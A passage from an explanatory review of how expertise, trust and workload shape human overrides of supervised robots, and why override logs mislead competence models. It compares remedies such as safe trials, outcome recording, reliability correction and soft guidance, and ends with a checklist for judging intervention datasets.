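*Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on practice. In the study, 27 people (11 novices, 11 with moderate experience and five experienced operators) watched a simulated tracked robot explore tunnels. The robot ran navigation software from a team that had competed in a search-and-rescue contest.

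All participants watched the same four recorded runs. In each one, the robot eventually got stuck or chose a poor route at a place the researchers had planned. Participants could intervene once per run by setting a point for the robot to drive to. The run then ended, and the researchers later simulated what the robot would have done with that help. They compared the area it explored in the simulation with the area it explored when left alone, which can't be observed after a normal override.

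Novices intervened earlier than the other two groups, who waited until closer to the planned failure. The novices reacted to obvious signs, such as a robot standing still near a wall. One moderately experienced participant said they gave the robot 10 to 20 seconds because it sometimes freed itself in that time. This participant also noticed that the robot had stopped, but had a better idea than the novices of what it meant.

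The robot explored more after help from experienced and moderately experienced operators than after help from novices. Help from novices was not reliably better than none. A competence model that learned from the novices' interventions would therefore mark places as too difficult for the robot even though it did about as well there without their help.

In one run, the robot did better alone than with human help. It moved without serious trouble until late in the run, when it chose a long tunnel it had already explored instead of a short new one. Few participants noticed the mistake. Practice in spotting a stuck robot helped little because nothing had visibly gone wrong.

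It is less clear that operators need practice with the same robot. The moderately experienced group knew something about robotics but had never used this simulator, yet did almost as well as the experienced operators. General knowledge of robotics may be enough to recognise common problems, such as a robot getting stuck.

The reported tests also make the differences between groups look more certain than they are, though the differences may be real. Jiang and colleagues report 96 error degrees of freedom, a measure of how much independent information a test has. They had 27 people with four runs each, or 108 observations, and 12 combinations of group and run. Since 108 − 12 = 96, they seem to have treated each person's four runs as independent. But someone who intervenes early once will probably do so again, so a comparison between groups should rest mainly on the 27 people, which leaves 24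 degrees of freedom. With only five experienced operators, one unusual person could also shift that group's results considerably.

The results on area explored have a further problem. Jiang and colleagues report a p-value below 0.001 for the difference between the more experienced groups and the others, but 0.036 for the overall comparison of all the groups. Such a weak overall result is hard to reconcile with such strong pairwise differences.

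After the experiment, participants rated their confidence in their interventions from 1 to 10. Only 19 gave complete answers:

| Group | People who answered | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 7 | 7.0 |
| Moderately experienced | 7 | 4.2 |
| Experienced | 5 | 6.8 |

The reported F statistic of 23.29 does not match the published averages and spreads, which give an F of about 9. An F that large would still be unlikely if the groups were equally confident, with a probability of roughly 0.002. But eight people are missing, and they may have differed from the rest.

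Novices were as confident as experienced operators, although their help was less useful. Jiang and colleagues suggest that novices may overestimate themselves while the middle group is more aware of its limitations. The second claim is doubtful because the middle group's interventions worked well, so its members may instead have been underconfident. Each run ended when a participant intervened, so participants never saw the results of their interventions and could have learned little about when to trust themselves. Each participant also gave only one overall confidence rating, so the study cannot show whether anyone was more confident in their better interventions.

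### Trust and workload

A supervisor may intervene more or less often even when the robot's ability hasn't changed. Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava (2024), in *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, studied 33 people supervising a simulated robot that collected objects from grocery shelves. When an obstacle blocked its direct path, the robot succeeded 75% of the time throughout the experiment. Using a model, the researchers estimated that in these harder trials, people let the robot act 94% of the time when their trust was high and 43% when it was low.

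The model infers trust partly from interruptions, so a link between low trust and more interruptions is to be expected. The estimate for low trust is also uncertain by about 15 percentage points in either direction. But the model's trust estimates rose with the trust people reported in surveys, which suggests that they reflect more than a habit of interrupting.

This experiment is close to a zero-validity environment for the supervisor. People had to interrupt before the robot tried to collect the object, and a random draw decided whether an attempt would succeed. They could see that a blocked path was risky but had no apparent way to tell which attempts would fail. About three quarters of the interruptions in harder trials must therefore have prevented a success. Under the scoring rules, letting the robot try was worth 1.25 points on average and interrupting was worth zero, so people would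 have scored more by never interrupting.

Interrupting the robot can also prevent trust from recovering. In the model, a success in a harder trial restored low trust with a probability of 64%, but a supervisor who keeps stepping in never sees such a success. The model also counts every interruption as a bad experience with the robot, even though the robot may have been about to succeed.

In *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, Mangalindan and Srivastava (2024) had 11 people keep a cursor on a moving ball while supervising a robot. On an 11-point scale, their trust averaged 7.37 after the robot succeeded, 6.60 after it failed and 6.17 after they interrupted it. People probably already trusted the robot less before they interrupted it, so the last figure does not prove that interrupting harms trust more than a failure does. When the researchers' model accounted for earlier trust,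 failures lowered trust more than interruptions did.

In the harder trials, they estimated the probability that a person would let the robot act as

P(rely) = 1 / (1 + e^−(0.20T + 0.40G − 2.7))

where *T* is trust and *G* is engagement in the ball task on the previous trial, with 10 the highest value of *G*. From this we can calculate how often people would interrupt:

| | Highly engaged (G = 9) | Less engaged (G = 7) |
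|---|---|---|
| Higher trust (T = 7) | 9% | 18% |
| Lower trust (T = 4) | 15% | 29% |

The same robot would get about three times as many interruptions in one corner of the table as in the opposite corner. A competence model that did not account for the ball task could rate the robot as more competent when its supervisor is busy. The exact percentages are uncertain with only 11 people, but the problem is serious for any system that assumes people's habits are fixed.

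A robot can also change how often people interrupt it. Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava programmed theirs to ask for help in harder trials when trust was probably low. This reduced interruptions and raised the team's median score from 69 to 84, but fewer interruptions did not mean that the robot had become better at collecting objects.

### Comparing the remedies

The most direct remedy is to find out what the robot would have done if it had not been stopped. In the example with 135 stops, the supervisor could press a button whenever they would stop the robot, and the robot would carry on anyway in a random sample of these cases. If it carried on 30 times, it would succeed in about 21. This gives an estimate that 70% of the stops were needless, or about 54% to 86% allowing for chance. If 70% is right, the other 30% of the 135 stops, or about 40, prevented failures. Adding the ten failures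 that the supervisor missed gives 50 in 1,000 actions, which is the true rate.

Such trials are acceptable only where failure is harmless, for example with plastic cups in place of glass. However, the supervisor may be less cautious with plastic, and the robot may handle it differently. Jiang and colleagues used simulation, which avoids the damage, to show both outcomes from the same starting point. The results depend on the simulator's accuracy, and they acknowledge that their simulated tunnels cannot reproduce all the uncertainties of the field.

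Recording outcomes as well as overrides takes less work. In *ARMADA*, Yu, Lv and colleagues (2025) tested an automatic failure detector on four real tasks, such as hanging a mug and folding a towel. They counted a run as a failure if the robot did not finish within a time limit. Because this standard did not depend on anyone's opinion, they could count both missed failures and false alarms. They report nearly 95% accuracy, averaged over failed and successful runs. A time limit counts a slow success as a failure, so someone has to set it sensibly.

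In the invented example, recording outcomes would reveal the ten failures that the supervisor missed, but not the 95 needless stops, because the stopped actions never finished. Outcomes are therefore worth recording everywhere, but the safe trials are still needed.

Once a robot has enough recorded outcomes, it can use them to decide when it needs help. In *UniIntervene*, Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a program on successful and failed runs to estimate how close a robot is to success. The program adds up how far recent progress has fallen short of the expected rate and intervenes when the shortfall persists. A brief setback, such as letting go of an object to grasp it again, should not trigger an intervention. Across five tasks, human control fell from 34.3% to 14.6% of the robot's steps, while the success rate rose from 81% to 88%. These results show that the whole system saved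 labour. To learn how many of the program's interventions were needed, researchers would have to let the robot continue in some of those cases.

A third approach is to estimate how reliable each supervisor is and correct for it. If she stops a share *h* of failures and a share *f* of sound actions, and we observe that she stops a share *s* of all actions, then

failure rate = (s − f) / (h − f)

With the numbers from the example, this is (0.135 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 5%. The answer is very sensitive to *f*. If we wrongly believed that she stops 12% of sound actions, we would get about 2%, and if we believed she stops 8%, we would get nearly 8%. Estimating *h* and *f* also requires some cases with known outcomes. The threshold and variation that McPherson and colleagues estimated describe when a person steps in, but to tell how often the person is right, we have to compare this with what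 the robot can do. The estimates would also need regular updating, since trust and workload change people's behaviour.

The fourth remedy is to treat corrections as soft guidance. Teegavarapu and colleagues propose giving the robot a small bonus for actions that a human chose during a takeover, so that it explores them more. The robot keeps two estimates of how good each action is. One includes the bonus and guides what the robot tries, while the other uses only success at the task. The bonus does not spread to the moments before the takeover, when the robot was going wrong, and its influence fades as interventions become rarer.

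With a two-armed robot, this method put a bottle into a backpack's side pocket in 50% of attempts, while the best alternative never succeeded. It poured coffee beans successfully in 70% of attempts, compared with 30%, though each method had only ten attempts at this task. *ROVE* also doesn't treat all human actions as correct, and gives more weight to those with higher value estimates. Over three rounds of training, success on its two tasks rose from 45% to 80% and from 57% to 87%.

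Soft guidance works well for teaching a robot what to do, because the robot can discard a poor correction when another action works better. Soft guidance doesn't show where the robot is competent. A competence model could apply the same principle by treating an override as tentative evidence of a weakness, then revising that assessment using the results of the robot's later attempts. But if the robot hands over control whenever there is such evidence, it will make no attempts to learn from, so this approach also requires some safe trials.

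### Judging an intervention dataset

| Condition | Good sign | Warning sign | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible cues precede failure | Supervisors foresee most failures in test runs | Failures are sudden, or the robot looks the same whether or not it has noticed a danger | Make the robot's intentions visible, and do not count silence as approval |
| Supervisors have had relevant practice | They have often watched this robot, or similar ones, recover or fail unaided | They are new to the work, or the robot has changed since they learned | Practise on recorded runs, and log who intervened |
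| Supervisors learn whether they were right | They see what the robot would have done | Every takeover ends the attempt, and nobody follows it up | Show them a simulated continuation |
| The outcomes behind overrides are known | The robot carried on in a random sample of would-be stops | The dataset counts every override as a failure | Run safe trials or simulations |
| The outcomes of other actions are known | Someone recorded whether each task succeeded | The dataset counts every action without an override as a success | Measure success independently of the supervisor |
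| Errors are similar across situations | Needless stops and missed failures are about as common in each kind of situation | Some situations make supervisors nervous although the robot copes well | Estimate the supervisor's reliability separately for each situation |
| Supervisors' habits are stable | Override rates stay steady while the robot and its tasks stay the same | Rates change after a failure or when supervisors are busy | Record trust and workload, and update the estimates |
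| Each override points to the right moment | The log includes the time before the takeover | The dataset blames only the robot's last action | Look for when progress began to stall |
| Corrections are good examples | The human's actions lead to success faster than the robot's | The dataset includes hesitant opening movements | Treat corrections as soft guidance, and mark the adaptation stage |
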